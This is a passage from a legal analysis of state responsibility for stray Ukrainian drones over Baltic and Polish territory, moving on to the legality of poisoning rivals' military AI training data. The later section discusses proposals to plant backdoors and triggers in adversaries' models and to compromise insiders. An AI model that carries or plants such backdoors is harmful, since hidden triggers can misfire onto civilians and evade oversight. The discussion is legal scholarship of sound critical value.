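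Russia blamed the Baltic states, accusing them of letting Ukraine use their airspace. They denied it, and the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia did not intend to present proof, according to Kommersant's *Песков*. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* quotes Poland's defence minister, who put some of the burden on Ukraine and said it had to be more precise.

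A similar dispute arose in September 2025, when drones crossed into Poland during a night of Russian and Ukrainian strikes. The Belarusian Ministry of Defence's *Statement by Chief of the General Staff of the Armed Forces* blamed "the parties' electronic warfare assets" for drones that went off course, but did not identify whose drones they were. Fakti's *Due to electronic jamming! Belarus also shot down errant drones* (2025) reports that Poland said they were Russian. Polish ministers denied that the crossing was an accident.

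In the 2026 cases, Ukraine's armed forces launched the drones, so attribution to Ukraine is straightforward. Force majeure could excuse the intrusions. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather driving a state's aircraft into another state's territory, and a false satellite signal can have the same effect. But after March, Ukraine could hardly call the risk unforeseen. In Actualno's *Русия нарочно отклонява украинските дронове към Прибалтика?*, Pevkur suggested destroying drones remotely when they left their course, as a precaution. If Ukraine could have done this reliably and chose not to, its excuse would be much weaker. In Ukraine's favour, Herem said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets. If there were 3,000, the 39 entries would amount to 1.3%.

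Estonia has shown little interest in pressing a claim. Its foreign minister said the destruction of Russian refineries and bases made the stray drones acceptable, according to BlackSeaNews' *Глава МЗС Естонії*. A state may waive a claim against an ally for political reasons, but the waiver does not mean that the ally did nothing wrong.

Russia's responsibility depends on whether its operators were steering drones towards NATO countries or only defending their own ports, which Military Times considered unclear. Spoofing a drone's receiver might let them choose where it goes next, but jamming it would not. If they deliberately guided armed drones into Latvia, Latvia could accuse Russia of using force against it, much as C could accuse B. If they only pushed the drones away from a port, they were defending against an attack, although each incident made it easier for them to predict where the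 drones would end up.

### Poisoning before any war

B could have poisoned A's data years before the strike. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States do this to rivals such as China and Russia. He would run the operations as covert action under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. He expects compromising an engineer inside the rival's programme to work best, though it is also the riskiest method. His other options include distorting the data gradually and planting backdoors.

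Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but he would follow its principles as a matter of policy. Planners would choose military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Title 50 gives American officials authority under American law, but it would not be a defense to a claim by State C, because a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking international law.

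A more serious difficulty with the proposal is that Conti lists misfires among the ways poisoning would weaken a rival's forces. He also warns that a misfire could cause physical destruction and that the rival might then blame the United States for civilian deaths. If a planner wrote down that misfires were an expected benefit and a poisoned missile later hit a cruise ship, the document would help C prove that the strike was foreseeable.

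Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, consider a less dangerous target, the data that China uses for AI research. In a summary of their chapter, Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they think poisoning data would rarely amount to a use of force. It would be unlawful intervention only if it were coercive, which depends on the saboteur's aim. Corrupting data to dictate China's decisions might qualify, but a carefully limited operation that only slows its research might not. They do not recommend such operations, and they reject the idea that China's research would justify one as self-defence.

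Their reasoning is more persuasive for a research laboratory than for A's fleet. Many people would have to make further decisions before a spoiled experiment hurt anyone, whereas the underwater vehicles were built to fire without human approval. A saboteur may also not know which kind of system will use the data.

Samuel White, who co-wrote the essay on AI-to-AI perfidy, addresses that problem in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), subtitled "Poisoned Wells Before The War". A saboteur who contaminates an armoured vehicle's petrol causes visible harm fairly soon, and few civilians suffer. Poisoned data may do nothing for years, spread through shared datasets into civilian systems, and prove impossible to remove from models trained on it. White argues that the law of armed conflict cannot apply retroactively to poisoning that took place before a war began, and that human rights law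 covers only part of the problem.

White therefore looks to the Martens Clause, a provision first adopted in 1899, under which principles of humanity continue to protect people when no treaty covers the situation. Most lawyers think it applies only in war. He would use it in peacetime to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems are to civilians, and whether anyone could still control or reverse the damage. He admits that the clause would not supply detailed rules or help identify the culprit.

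The Charter's ban on force applies in peacetime, so C could invoke it against B without relying on the Martens Clause. The gap White describes is wider when poison meant for a navy spreads to something like a hospital's supply software and patients suffer in ways that nobody traces to an attack. *Corfu Channel* offers some precedent for extending humanitarian principles to such cases. The court based Albania's duty to warn ships partly on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". A state that learns its poison has reached a hospital could have a similar duty to warn, although Albania's duty concerned mines in its own waters. A warning would also require the state to admit what it had done.
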